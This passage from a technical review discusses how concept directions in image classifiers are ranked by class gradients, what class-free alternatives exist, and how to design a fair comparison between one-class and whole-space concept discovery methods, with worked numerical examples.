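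Graziani and colleagues define the class score as the predicted probability, not the logit. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two logits. That factor is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so the ranking depends mainly on pictures the network is unsure about.

### A sign that should not matter

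SVD does not determine the sign of a singular vector, so the software may return either (0.8, −0.6) or (−0.8, 0.6). The choice does not affect the result of the formula above, because reversing the vector changes the sign of both projections and leaves their product at 4.4.

The version for image classifiers, in Appendix B of the same paper, first multiplies the activation and the gradient coordinate by coordinate, then averages over the positions in the image, and only then projects the result onto the singular vectors. In the example, the coordinate products are (8, −2), and their projection is 7.6 on (0.8, −0.6) and −7.6 on (−0.8, 0.6). With the method as printed, the arbitrary sign of a singular vector could therefore move a direction from the top of the zebra list to the bottom.

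*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023), a longer account, contains the same formulas, though the code may well do something else. Projecting before multiplying, as in the general formula, would solve the problem. Ranking by the absolute value of z would too, but it would mix directions that count for zebras with directions that count against them.

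The formulas also don't define k′, the class whose gradient they use for pictures of other classes. If k′ is each picture's own class, the formulas compare how much the zebra score depends on a direction with how much the other classes' scores depend on it. If k′ is always the zebra class, they compare the zebra score's response to the direction in zebra pictures with its response in other pictures, which is roughly what ECLAD measures. The two readings can rank directions differently.

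### Results on Inception-v3

In the shorter paper, Graziani and colleagues applied the method to a layer near the end of an Inception-v3 network, using one in every hundred ImageNet training images, or about 13 per class. They kept one direction per class and found the fins of the lionfish, the coat of the zebra, the graphics and tyres of the police van, and the glossy reflections of the bubble.

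They then tested ten concepts on 30 participants. Each question showed four image regions from one concept and one from another. Participants picked out the intruder with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.20 for guessing. Agreement with the names other participants had given the concepts was above 91% for every question.

Graziani and colleagues tested whether the network relies on the concepts by hiding the pixels where each concept was strongest. Hiding the most important concept degraded performance on about 400 of the 1,000 classes, and hiding the top five degraded it on 962.

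These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the method hides a fifth of the picture for each concept, namely every pixel above the 80th percentile of the concept's map. If five concepts lie in different places, hiding them all removes the whole picture.

The longer paper adds a better test, which changes the layer instead of the picture. For each concept, the test zeroes the weights that correspond to the largest entries of the concept's vector (204 of 2,048 for the top lionfish concept). Removing five concepts lowered accuracy from 0.920 to 0.785 on training images and from 0.762 to 0.676 on validation images. Zeroing random weights lowered it only to 0.89 and 0.734, respectively. The concepts therefore matter more than random weights, although zeroing a weight also damages any other direction that uses it.

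Neither test shows that the gradients helped. Showing that would require removing the same singular vectors in order of singular value and checking whether accuracy falls more slowly.

The longer paper says it used one in ten images, not one in a hundred, yet it reports the same 0.88, 400 and 962. Both papers also state that the method flagged 23% of the images as outliers and that these made up 0.2% of ImageNet, which fits only a sample of one in a hundred.

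Once the directions have been chosen, the outlier search needs no gradient. It flags pictures that contain unusual amounts of a concept, such as drawings, blurred photographs and pictures of several objects. The network was right on 90% of the flagged training pictures and 93% of the rest. It was right on 92% of the pictures flagged using random directions, so the chosen directions have only a small advantage.

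### How late the class enters

This method computes one set of singular vectors across all 1,000 classes and ranks them separately for each class. ICE and CRAFT instead find different directions for each class.

Because the pool of images is mixed, a direction can respond to images from several classes. The zebra direction in Graziani and colleagues also responds to a restaurant menu, whose text forms black and white stripes. The top direction for police vans responds to tyres and police graphics, but also to the chests of dogs, which would rarely appear in a search limited to pictures of police vans.

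The longer paper adds a step to separate such mixtures. It takes the pictures with the largest amounts of a singular vector, groups them by hierarchical clustering to find the number of clusters, then runs k-means with that number. It discards very small clusters, such as those with fewer than five pictures, and uses the centres of the rest as concept directions. The police van direction splits into one for the police logo and one for dog fur. Another singular vector splits into babies, teddy bears and necklaces.

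These new directions are no longer at right angles to each other, and they differ from the old ones in more than order. But the clustering uses no class score. The class only determines which singular vectors to split, so someone could split all of them without choosing a class.

### Contrasts between two classes

Graziani and colleagues also ran the method on smaller groups of classes, including ten dog breeds and pairs such as rugby ball and soccer ball. For the two ball classes, they kept three directions per class. The ball's shape ranked first for rugby, while its pattern ranked first for soccer, followed by its shape. The third directions responded to players on the field, including their jerseys and socks.

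In these experiments, the class determines both the pool and the ranking, so the results do not show what re-ranking alone would do with directions from all of ImageNet.

For a comparison of two classes, the obvious score to differentiate is the difference between their logits. With a linear head, the gradient of this score is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Anything that raises both logits equally leaves the score unchanged.

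Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, use the classes before extracting any directions. For a single class, they collect about 500 images that the network assigns to it and calculate how much each patch contributes to the class's logit. They set patches with a negative contribution to zero, multiply the others by their contribution, and run NMF on the result to get four concepts. They assume all four are relevant, so they do not rank them.

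To contrast two classes, they keep only the patches that contribute most to each class and train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then weight each patch by the classifier's output instead of its contribution, and use NMF to extract the concepts that favour one class over the other.

They test the concepts by stitching together one picture for each of the four and checking whether the network recognises the class. This failed when the concepts came from the Alaskan malamute alone. The network gave the stitched image a probability of 0.42 for "Siberian husky" and only 0.26 for "Alaskan malamute". With the concepts from the contrast, the network gave "Alaskan malamute" a probability of 0.81.

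This suggests that the concepts behind a class can be quite different from those that separate it from a similar class. Herdt and Otero Baguer count roughly one million ordered pairs of classes to contrast among the 1,000 in ImageNet, so a single ranking for the whole network still requires combining many comparisons.

### Why a gradient needs one number

A gradient describes how one number changes. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 outputs, so moving an activation along a direction produces 1,000 rates of change. The gradients of all the outputs form a matrix called the Jacobian, with one row per class. Ranking the directions requires a single number for each direction, which Graziani and colleagues get by choosing one class's row.

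The simplest way to avoid picking a row is to average all of them. With probabilities, this fails completely. The probabilities of all classes always add up to one, so any change that raises some must lower others by the same total. For a linear head, the gradient of class k's probability is

pₖ (wₖ − Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ),

and adding this up over all classes gives exactly zero. Every direction gets the same score, for every image. Since Graziani and colleagues use probabilities, this is what would happen to their score if one simply averaged the gradients over classes.

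Averaging the logits avoids the zero, but a direction that raises all logits by 5 may then have the highest average, even though softmax cancels the shift and no prediction changes.

The z-scores also need a target class, because they compare one class with all the others. Computing the difference in the numerator for each class in turn, with each picture's own class as k′, does not solve this, because the differences cancel out over classes of equal size. A class-free version therefore has to replace both the gradient and the comparison.

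### Grass, stripes and sharp focus

Suppose a network has four classes and a linear head, and an SVD has found three directions. Each direction's average activation over the images is 1, so the product of average activation and gradient equals the direction's entry in the class's weight vector.

| Class | Grass | Stripes | Sharp focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Cow | 1 | −1 | 5 |
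| Camel | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| Submarine | −2.5 | −1 | 5 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The plain average ranks sharp focus first, even though sharp focus raises all four logits equally and so cannot influence which class the network chooses. Grass and stripes do influence the choice, but both average to 0 because their positive and negative entries cancel.

Subtracting the average weight vector, (0, 0, 5), from each class removes the part that softmax ignores. The entries for sharp focus all become 0, and those for grass and stripes stay the same. To stop the remaining entries from cancelling, one can average their absolute values:

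- grass: (2.5 + 1 + 1 + 2.5) / 4 = 1.75
- stripes: (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.5.

Grass comes first. But if one takes the largest absolute value instead of the average, stripes come first, with 3 against 2.5.

Both rankings are reasonable. Grass has a moderate effect on several classes, while stripes have a large effect on one. The average suits someone who wants to know which directions the network uses most widely, and the maximum suits someone who doesn't want to miss a concept that is vital to a single class. The original method doesn't tell us which to choose, because it ranked directions for only one class at a time.

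The difference is likely to grow with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a direction that shifts one logit by 10 and leaves the others unchanged has a mean absolute value of only about 0.02 after centring. A direction that shifts half the logits up by 0.1 and the other half down by 0.1 has a mean absolute value of 0.1, five times as much. The average would therefore lower the rank of a concept found in only one class, which SVD on a broad pool already tends to rank low.

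### Other class-free rankings

There are several more ways to get one number per direction.

One is to take the length of the column of class responses, which for a set of directions means measuring the Jacobian along each of them. This squares the responses, so large ones count for more than in the mean absolute value. In the example, the root mean square after subtracting the average weight vector is 1.90 for grass and 1.73 for stripes. This centered value equals the root mean square of all pairwise contrasts, including the zero contrast of each class with itself, divided by √2. So this measure ranks directions by how well they separate two classes picked at random.

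Another option is to use the class the network predicts for each image. This fits the original formula well, because each image again has a single score to differentiate. However, the result depends on the mix of classes in the images. Suppose each direction has an average amount of 1 in the pictures of every class, and we average the absolute values from the table after subtracting the average weight vector. Stripes then rank above grass if the pool contains more than three times as many zebras as submarines. The mix of predicted classes could be very uneven in a pool such as Broden, which the classifier was not trained on.

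The training loss is also a single number. For an image with the correct label y, the usual cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, and with a linear head its gradient is

Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ − w_y.

This gradient ignores anything that raises all logits equally, so there is no need to subtract an average. However, it is close to zero when the network is confident and right. Take a picture with one unit each of grass, stripes and sharp focus, and assume the constants in the head are zero. The network gives "zebra" a probability of 99.5%. If the picture is labelled "zebra", the gradient along stripes has a size of about 0.02. If it is labelled "cow", the size is about 3.98, roughly 200 times as large. Ranking directions by this gradient therefore mainly reflects their role in mistakes, including mistakes in the labels. The ranking also requires class labels, and a concept dataset such as Broden does not have ImageNet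 class labels.

Output entropy, which EDDP uses for Uncertainty Region Alignment, can be computed without labels. Its gradient shows whether moving along a direction makes the network more or less certain. But if the network is evenly split between two classes, entropy is at its maximum and its gradient is zero, even along a direction that would raise one class's score above the other's. A ranking by entropy could therefore miss directions that would change the prediction in close cases.

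One can also remove a direction, instead of using gradients, and see how the probabilities change. In the same picture, removing stripes lowers the probability of "zebra" from 99.5% to 79.4%, and removing grass lowers it to 94.8%. Removing sharp focus changes nothing. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities would summarize the change across all classes. Removing a direction measures the effect of a large change directly, whereas a gradient describes only the effect of a small one, but the altered activations may be unlike any the head normally receives.

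| Class-free score | What it tends to rank highly | First in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of logit gradients | Directions that raise most logits, even if no prediction changes | Sharp focus |
| Mean absolute value, centred | Directions with some effect on many classes | Grass |
| Maximum absolute value, centred | Directions with a large effect on at least one class | Stripes |
| Jacobian norm, centred | Directions that separate many pairs of classes | Grass |
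| Predicted class, centred | Directions that matter to classes common in the pool | Depends on the pool |
| Loss gradient | Directions involved in errors and uncertain predictions | Depends on images and labels |
| Output entropy | Directions that change how certain the network is | Depends on the images |
| Change after removal | Directions on which current predictions rely | Depends on the images |

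"Centred" means after subtracting the average over classes.

The approach closest to the original method would be to rank the directions for each class, keep the top M from each list, and use every direction that appears in at least one of them. But a class may have no direction with a positive entry. In the example, the centred entries for "submarine" are −2.5 for grass, −1 for stripes and 0 for sharp focus, so sharp focus would come first and enter the merged list. This is less likely with hundreds of directions, but it shows that even the ranking for a single class depends on whether it uses signed or absolute values.

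Doumanoglou and colleagues combine class effects in two of these ways when they evaluate finished dictionaries. Their influence score measures how consistently each class's probability changes when activations move along a direction, then averages the absolute values over all classes and directions. Averaging over classes alone would give each direction a single score, much like the mean absolute value above. They also count the directions that significantly affect at least one class, which is closer to taking the maximum. Either method could have been used to re-rank the PCA directions, though testing every direction against every class takes far more computation than one gradient.

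### Gradients in dictionary learning

Researchers have already used gradients to find directions without naming a class, at least in language models. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) changed how a sparse autoencoder chooses which of its directions to use. They worked with GPT-2, a small language model that predicts the next word or word fragment in a text.

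They started from the idea that reconstruction error is a poor measure of what a network uses. When they changed GPT-2's activations by a fixed amount, the effect on its loss varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction of the change. An ordinary autoencoder, like NMF, does not account for this, so it may miss a direction that is small in the activations but has a large effect on the output.

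The ordinary version of their autoencoder keeps the k largest entries of z for each activation and sets the others to zero. The gradient version keeps the k entries with the largest value of

zᵢ + β zᵢ |dᵢ · ∇L|,

where dᵢ is the direction that entry i writes, ∇L is the gradient of the model's prediction loss and β sets how much the gradient counts. Suppose two entries are 3 and 1, the gradients along their directions are 0.1 and 4, and β is 1. Their scores are 3 + 0.3 = 3.3 and 1 + 4 = 5, so the autoencoder keeps the smaller entry.

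The second term is an activation multiplied by a gradient, as in Graziani and colleagues, but here it affects training. Entries that are not selected receive no updates for that activation, so the gradient helps determine the directions themselves as well as their order.

Olmo and colleagues compared the two versions on one layer of GPT-2. When they added a learned direction to the activations, the words associated with it gained over five times as much probability, on average, as with the ordinary autoencoder. Other words gained less. With 32 active entries per activation, 34% of the entries were never used, compared with 43% for the ordinary autoencoder, and the reconstructions were about as accurate. Very large values of β made the results worse, so the size of the activations still carried useful information.

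These results show that a gradient can improve a dictionary without a target class, but not that the loss would be the best choice for an image classifier. Text needs no separate labels because the next word is the correct answer, whereas a pool of images needs class labels. Using the network's own predictions as labels would avoid this, but the ranking would no longer emphasise mistakes, and images it classifies confidently would still contribute almost nothing.

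A related approach uses no labels. As Olmo and colleagues describe it, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains the autoencoder to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's original outputs and its outputs from the reconstructed activations. FACE uses the same kind of penalty for image classifiers, one class at a time. An autoencoder trained this way may preserve the outputs by using parts of the latent space that real activations do not reach. Olmo and colleagues cite this as a possible reason why the end-to-end autoencoder's directions appear to have less influence than those of ordinary autoencoders.

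The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists optimising the effect on model behaviour among the standard variations on the sparse autoencoder. Using the rest of the network to select directions, without specifying a class, is therefore an established idea.

Doumanoglou and colleagues go too far in calling class-free re-ranking "not feasible". Several versions are easy to compute, and most need only the gradients that the original method already uses. They are more justified in saying that the algorithm would require "further adaptation", because Graziani and colleagues ask which directions distinguish one class from the rest, and that question has no single equivalent for a whole network. Whoever adapts the ranking has to decide whether a direction should count for affecting many classes, for being vital to one, or for causing mistakes. Grass and stripes swap places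 in the ranking depending on which of the first two criteria is used.

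## Setting up a fair comparison

A fair comparison of the two searches changes only where a class enters the procedure. The ResNet18 that Doumanoglou and colleagues studied, which has 365 scene classes and 512 dimensions, is a convenient network for this comparison.

Before running any experiments, the researcher should write down whether the comparison will test the claim that searching one class at a time explains a class better, or the claim that searching the whole latent space describes the layer better. If a dictionary contains a direction for wallpaper that affects no class, for example, that direction is useless for explaining the "bedroom" logit but useful for describing what the layer represents. Fixing the claim first also stops the researcher from choosing whichever measure gave good results.

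### What to keep the same

Both searches should use the same discovery method, such as NMF or a sparse autoencoder. Comparing ICE, which uses NMF, on single classes with EDDP on all classes would mix the effect of the images with the differences between NMF and EDDP.

The single-class and whole-space searches also need the same access to the classifier's head. FACE and EDDP both use the head, but plain NMF doesn't. FACE run on single classes should therefore be compared with the same FACE objective run on images of all classes.

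The methods should also use the same kind of activation vectors. For their NMF baseline, Doumanoglou and colleagues averaged each grid of patch embeddings down to 2 by 2 to save computation. Each vector NMF used was therefore an average over roughly a quarter of a picture, and was more likely to mix several concepts than the single-patch vectors EDDP used.

The two searches should also draw on the same images. With 400 training images from each of the 365 classes, the whole-space search uses all 146,000 and each one-class search uses the 400 from its class. These sets differ in both size and variety. Fitting a third dictionary on 400 images drawn from all classes shows how much size alone matters.

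Discovery, naming and scoring each need their own images. Naming a direction with Broden means picking the best match among 1,197 concepts, and some matches will look good by luck. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore name detectors on one part of the dataset and score them on another. Both dictionaries must also be named using the same images, because Ramaswamy and colleagues found that names changed substantially with the probe dataset.

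Tuning can matter as much as the protocol. On EfficientNet, a small change to EDDP's target for the margin around each threshold raised the score for distinct concepts from 16.5 to 23.0. Some settings also have a different effect in a smaller pool. EDDP's minimum of 400 patches per detector is a tiny share of Broden, but 2% of the patches in 400 pictures. The researcher should try the same number of settings for each search and choose the best settings using images kept out of the final scores.

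Equal computing time is harder to arrange, because searching one class at a time takes 365 small jobs and searching the whole latent space takes one large job. On ResNet18, EDDP's three training stages add up to 4,250 passes over the data. It is probably enough to report how long each search takes and check that neither improves much with more time.

### Dictionaries of very different sizes

Finding ten concepts per class gives 3,650 directions, about seven times as many as in the largest EDDP dictionary for this network. A direct comparison would favour the larger dictionary on measures that increase with the number of concepts found, and the smaller one on measures that penalise duplicates. A fair comparison therefore needs two tests, one with the same total number of directions and one with explanations of equal length.

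To compare equal numbers of directions, one can group the 3,650 directions from the per-class searches into 448 clusters by cosine similarity and keep the direction nearest each cluster's centre. The centre itself would be an average that no search returned. The whole-space search should then also return 448 directions rather than 512, because with 512 NMF could simply return the neurons. Merging may discard useful directions, so it is worth scoring the unmerged set as well.

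Explanations from the two searches should be the same length, because a person reading one sees perhaps ten concepts, whichever search produced them. For each class, the researcher ranks the directions in the whole-space dictionary by the same importance rule used for the one-class directions, such as average contribution to the logit, and keeps the top ten. The one-class search should also extract more than ten directions, say 25, and keep the top ten, so that it too has candidates to choose from.

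After dropping the other directions, the researcher can either keep the amounts of the remaining ones or fit them again. For example, with the earlier directions (1, 0, 0) for stripes and (1, 2, 0) for grass, the activation (4, 2, 0) contains three units of stripes and one of grass. If the researcher keeps only the stripes direction, its amount either stays at 3 or, when fitted again, becomes 4, because it now also covers part of the grass. Either rule is defensible as long as it applies to both dictionaries.

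Each dictionary should then be tested on both sets of measures. This means testing the merged one-class directions on the whole-layer measures, such as how many distinct labelled concepts they detect, what share of patches they cover and how well they rebuild patches from every class, and testing the whole-space dictionary on the class measures. Each search will probably do better on the measures that match its scope, so how far it falls behind on the other set is more informative.

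### Removing concepts and putting them back

The deletion and insertion scores quoted earlier for the one-class methods are areas calculated from accuracy curves. Let a(j) be the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the top j of k concepts have gone. The area under this curve is

area = (1/k) × the sum of [a(j − 1) + a(j)] / 2 for j from 1 to k.

Bhusal and colleagues define the deletion score as 1 minus the area under the curve, so a steep fall in accuracy gives a high score. For insertion, a(j) is the accuracy after adding the top j concepts to an empty activation, and the score is the area under the curve.

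Two related measures count concepts instead. The smallest sufficient set contains the fewest concepts that produce the right class on their own. The smallest destroying set contains the fewest whose removal changes the prediction.

Suppose a network has only two classes, zebra and horse, and the margin is the zebra logit minus the horse logit. The network predicts "zebra" whenever the margin is positive. In one zebra picture, stripes add 3 to the margin, ears add 2 and grass adds 1, while a constant term subtracts 2.5.

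| Concepts removed or added so far | Margin during deletion | Margin during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Stripes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stripes, ears | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Stripes, ears, grass | −2.5 | 3.5 |

During deletion, a(j) goes 1, 1, 0, 0, so the area and the deletion score are both 0.5. During insertion, it goes 0, 1, 1, 1, so the score is 0.83. Stripes alone are sufficient for "zebra", but removing only stripes does not change the prediction, because ears and grass together still outweigh the constant. The smallest destroying set has two concepts, stripes and either of the others.

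Reversing the order, with grass first and stripes last, lowers the deletion score to 0.17 and the insertion score to 0.5, although the directions are the same. These scores therefore depend on the ranking as much as on the dictionary. Testing every combination of concepts finds the smallest sets without a ranking, and ten concepts have only 1,024 combinations.

The method of removing a concept also matters. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) uses two. One sets the concept's amount to zero and rebuilds the activation from the remaining concepts. The other subtracts the concept from the original activation, which keeps everything the dictionary fails to capture.

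Rebuilding activations from a bad dictionary can inflate its deletion score. CRAFT's train concepts kept only 40% of the predictions, so the curve would start at 0.4, and the deletion score would be 0.6 even if removing concepts changed nothing further. Subtracting concepts from the original activation avoids this problem, and dividing the curve by its starting value also helps.

Visser and colleagues subtract the activation's whole projection onto the direction, which can remove part of another concept too. In the earlier patch (4, 3), with its one unit of stripes and three of grass, this would leave (0, 3) and remove some of the grass. Subtracting only the one unit of stripes measured by the decoding direction leaves (3, 3), which is exactly the grass. A method that learns separate decoding directions should be allowed to use them for subtraction, with the plain projection as a second check.

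Grobrügge and colleagues hide or reveal parts of the picture instead of changing activations. They plot accuracy against the share of hidden pixels, so a concept cannot score well just by covering most of the picture. They also include a random order for comparison, and ACE did hardly better than it on insertion, which starts from a fully masked picture.

### How much of the prediction the concepts explain

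Completeness measures how much of the prediction a set of concepts accounts for, whatever their order. The framework of Kůr and colleagues distinguishes two ways to measure what is missing. The fidelity error compares the network's output f(x) with the output f_A(x) that the head gives for the reconstructed activation:

fidelity error = √(average of (f(x) − f_A(x))²).

The model completeness error is the lowest error that any function of the concept amounts could achieve, including functions quite unlike the network's head.

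In the earlier zebra example, the reconstruction missed 0.1 in the third coordinate, and the logit came out as 5 instead of 6. If the reconstruction missed the same 0.1 in every picture, the fidelity error would be 1. But adding 1 to every prediction would correct it, so the model completeness error would be 0. The concept amounts would contain all the information needed to predict the logit, and the error would come only from the reconstruction.

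On a real network, the two errors were close. Kůr and colleagues fitted five kinds of dictionary to a ResNet-50 with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. They used half of 25,000 ImageNet validation images for fitting and the other half for scoring, with three random seeds. Training new heads on the concept amounts lowered the error by at most about 9%. Since the fidelity error is also much easier to compute, it will usually be enough.

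The reconstruction error is a poorer substitute. It sets an upper limit on the fidelity error, but the fidelity error was only about a quarter of that limit just before the final layer and a tenth of it after the last convolutional stage. Most of what the dictionaries missed lay in directions that barely affect the head's output.

This experiment would make a good whole-space arm for the comparison because its images came from many classes and its scores came from a separate half of the data. However, it has no one-class arm, and it was designed to check how tight the theoretical limits are.

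Any 512 independent directions are fully complete, with both errors at zero, whether or not they mean anything. The 3,650 one-class directions would almost certainly also bring both errors to zero. Completeness is therefore informative only when comparing small dictionaries of equal size, such as ten directions per class. Kůr and colleagues say that the meaning of concepts needs to be evaluated separately.

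The choice of test images can also decide the result. A dictionary fitted on driveways may reconstruct driveways well and other scenes badly, but the network also has to give those other scenes a low "driveway" logit. Researchers can measure the error separately on new driveway images and on images of scenes that the network often confuses with driveways.

Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), which Vielhaben and colleagues developed after SSCCD, measures completeness from the network's weights alone. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD keeps SSCCD's multi-dimensional concepts and adds a subspace for everything orthogonal to them. Each activation is exactly the sum of its parts in these subspaces, so the logit is the sum of the parts' contributions and the head's bias. Splitting a class's weight vector in the same way shows how much of it the concepts cover.

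The zebra example shows how this differs from the fidelity error. The stripes and grass directions span the first two coordinates, and the weight vector is (2, −1, 10), so only 5/105 of its squared length, or about 5%, lies in the concept plane. Yet the reconstructed logit was off by only 1, because the activation's third coordinate is small, even though the head weights that coordinate heavily.

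Two papers that report "completeness" may therefore be measuring different things. In comparisons that include MCD, the number of dimensions has to match as well as the number of concepts, since ten concepts with five dimensions each use 50 directions.

### Thresholds, sizes and luck

PCA directions and neurons don't come with detection thresholds, so researchers have to choose them. Doumanoglou and colleagues counted the top 0.5% of values as detections for neurons and NMF, but the top 20% for PCA, following earlier papers in both cases. This difference alone can determine which method scores better. If a concept covers 2% of patches, a detector that fires on 20% of them cannot have a precision above 10%. A detector that fires on 0.5% could have perfect precision, but its recall could not exceed 25%.

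The published results do not quite fit these settings. If 512 PCA detectors each fired on 20% of patches, the average patch would get about 102 detections. The paper reports 10, a rate of about 2%. The same calculation gives 0.35% for neurons, so the PCA detectors still fired more than five times as often.

The simplest remedy is to make every detector fire on the same share of patches. Another is to compare average precision, which combines the precision at all levels of recall and needs no threshold. PCA with 512 directions had an average precision of 0.16, compared with 0.43 for the neurons and 0.51 for EDDP-U, so thresholds alone don't explain PCA's poor result. PCA may still have been at a disadvantage if the detectors used only one side of each direction. The sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary, so a fair test would try both.

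The abbreviation SDC can refer to two different measures. Ghorbani and colleagues, in their work on ACE, use it for "smallest destroying concepts", where a low number means that removing a few concepts is enough to change the prediction. Doumanoglou and colleagues use it for "Significant Direction Count", the number of directions that significantly influence at least one class, where a high number is better.

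Their count also depends on dictionary size. To correct for multiple testing, they divide the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of directions times the number of classes. With 512 directions and 365 classes, a result needs a p-value below about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. With 3,650 directions, the threshold would be about seven times stricter, but there would also be more directions to count.

Dictionary size also distorts the Gini index, which Bhusal and colleagues use to measure how far a few concepts dominate an explanation. Ten equally important concepts have a Gini index of 0. If the same ten belong to a dictionary of 448 concepts and the other 438 have no importance, the index is 0.98. The index should therefore cover only the ten concepts that the reader sees.

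Every score also needs a baseline of random directions. Random vectors are easy to beat. Ten randomly chosen patch embeddings from driveway pictures are a harder baseline, because they already contain whatever driveways have in common. If NMF on driveway pictures cannot beat these embeddings, its score is mostly due to the choice of pictures.

The results of NMF and sparse autoencoders depend on their starting points, so each search should run with several seeds, perhaps five or more. The researcher can then calculate the difference between the searches for each class, with an interval that reflects variation across both the seeds and the test images. Calculating it by class matters because an average gain of 0.02 over 365 classes could mean a small improvement in every class, or a gain of more than 0.36 in twenty classes and none in the rest.

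### Separating the images from the ranking

One-class methods usually differ from class-agnostic ones in both the pool of images they use and how they rank directions. To separate these effects, the researcher can run all four combinations of pool and ranking, with the same factorisation and ten directions kept in each.

The class ranking can use each direction's average contribution to the class's logit. The class-free rules produce different rankings, so the researcher has to choose one beforehand. The class-free ranking also needs images of all classes, even for a dictionary fitted on driveway images. On driveway images alone, removing a direction would mostly affect the "driveway" prediction, so the ranking would depend on the class again.

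Suppose the average insertion scores came out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Images used for discovery | Ranked for the class | Ranked without a class |
|---|---|---|
| One class | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| All classes | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Comparing only the usual one-class method (0.90) with a fully class-agnostic one (0.55) doesn't show how much of the 0.35 gap is due to the images, because the methods also differ in whether they use a class ranking. Changing the images lowers the score by only 0.02 with a class ranking, but by 0.31 without one. In this case the whole-space dictionary contains good directions for each class, but picking ten of them without knowing the class is difficult. The one-class dictionary hardly needs the ranking, because everything in it came from pictures of that class.

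Other results would call for other conclusions:

- If the one-class images win under both rankings, the whole-space dictionary probably lacks directions that the classes need. A larger dictionary might help, and the loss should be worst for concepts found in only a few classes.
- If the class ranking wins by the same amount for both pools and the images make no difference, a single dictionary for all classes is enough, and one can rank it again for each class.
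- If images of all classes win under both rankings, variety helps to separate concepts that always occur together within one class.

The last possibility has some theoretical support. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, comparing two classes is enough to isolate a concept that only one of them has. Pictures of a single class do not allow this comparison. However, the theorem applies to comparisons between known classes, so it does not show that mixing pictures without their labels would work equally well.

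Visser and colleagues tested part of the ranking question. They fitted ten NMF concepts to each class on a ResNet50 and changed only how they ranked the concepts. Their ranking uses each concept's effect on the margin between two classes, such as beagle and English foxhound. One concept learned from beagle pictures favoured the foxhound, and it mattered much more in this ranking than in the ordinary beagle ranking.

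Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the top two concepts in the new ranking affected the margin more than removing two at random. The advantage over the ordinary class ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the rival class. This supports using deletion to compare rankings of a fixed dictionary. But both rankings and all the dictionaries depend on a class. Visser and colleagues note that their definition also works for a shared dictionary, but they did not test one.

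### Data with known concepts

Part of the comparison should use data where the right answer is known. The artificial dataset that Doumanoglou and colleagues built for EDDP would be a good start. Each of its three classes combines two of the three concepts, so searching each class for two concepts should return six directions, two for each concept. A good merging rule should reduce these to three. The researcher can then check the cosine between each result and the true direction. Since NMF and PCA cannot represent these directions, both searches would have to use EDDP or a sparse autoencoder.

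The dataset has no concept that belongs to only one class. A larger version could have 100 classes, with one concept in a single class, another in ten and a third in all of them. By the earlier arithmetic, a whole-space PCA should lose the rarest concept first, and testing other methods on this version would show whether they lose it too. The data should not follow any method's assumptions too closely, or that method will have an advantage.

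A concept planted in a trained network makes a more realistic test. In the chess experiment, EDDP found the stamped word "rook" when it searched the pictures of all three pieces together. One could repeat the search with rook pictures only. The stamp appears on half of these, but on only about a sixth of the whole set if the classes are equally large. Making the stamp rarer would show at what frequency each search begins to miss it.

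### Asking people

Human studies test whether people can make sense of the concepts, which completeness cannot measure. Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 participants a picture with one region highlighted and asked which of five groups of example pictures the region belonged to. Each group represented a concept from the same class. Participants chose correctly 70% of the time with the researchers' own method, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, compared with 20% for guessing.

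Participants called half of MCD's concepts recognisable, slightly more than for ACE. But MCD's concepts for a given class looked so similar that people could not tell them apart. The study left out anyone who scored below 20%, which may have raised all three results a little.

Comparing one-class and whole-space searches fairly would require choosing the wrong answers carefully. Five concepts from a driveway dictionary might all be parts of driveways, while five random concepts from a whole-space dictionary might be sky, brick, wheels, water and text, which are easier to tell apart. To make the questions equally hard, all five concepts in each question should come from the ten directions chosen for the same class.

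Showing only the pictures that activate a direction most strongly can also mislead people. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a roundness direction tested on shapes ranging from squares to circles. The top pictures would all be circles, even though the direction responds to every rounded shape. The problem may be worse for a whole-space dictionary, where one direction can respond to different things in different classes. Participants should therefore also see pictures with moderate amounts of the concept.

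Another test is whether an explanation helps someone predict the network's output. ConSim gives this task to a language model. It is one of seven metrics in the library by Poché and colleagues, which already supports both kinds of search. The library is for language models, so it would need to be rebuilt for images.

### What existing frameworks can contribute

Many of the shared measures come from the 2023 framework of Fel and colleagues, which expressed the common methods as a single factorisation and so could score them all in the same way. The framework developed from one-class methods, and the later *Sparks of Explainability* still repeats the procedure for each class. The mathematics works equally well on images from mixed classes, so the measures can be used there too, but the original experiments do not show which images to use.

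EDDP is harder to fit into this comparison because it is not designed to rebuild activations. A researcher can still use it to rebuild them by starting from a fixed reference activation and adding each concept's encoding direction, scaled by the concept's amount. EDDP would probably have a larger reconstruction error than NMF, which minimises that error directly, so the fidelity error and deletion scores are fairer ways to compare them.

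Recent studies by Kůr and colleagues, Visser and colleagues, and Grobrügge and colleagues each cover part of the comparison, but none runs one-class and whole-space searches side by side.

### The objection that the two searches should not be ranked

Even if a comparison follows all these rules, one could object that the two searches answer different questions. Doumanoglou and colleagues called a direct comparison with the class-conditioned methods "unfair or infeasible". A set of directions can describe the layer well but explain "driveway" poorly, because most of the directions may represent things like sky and walls, which do little to separate one scene from another.

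The adaptations can also be criticized, because merging 3,650 directions or cutting 448 down to ten produces dictionaries that differ from the ones originally proposed. A poor score might be due to the merging rule or the cut, and the original dictionary might have done well in its intended use.
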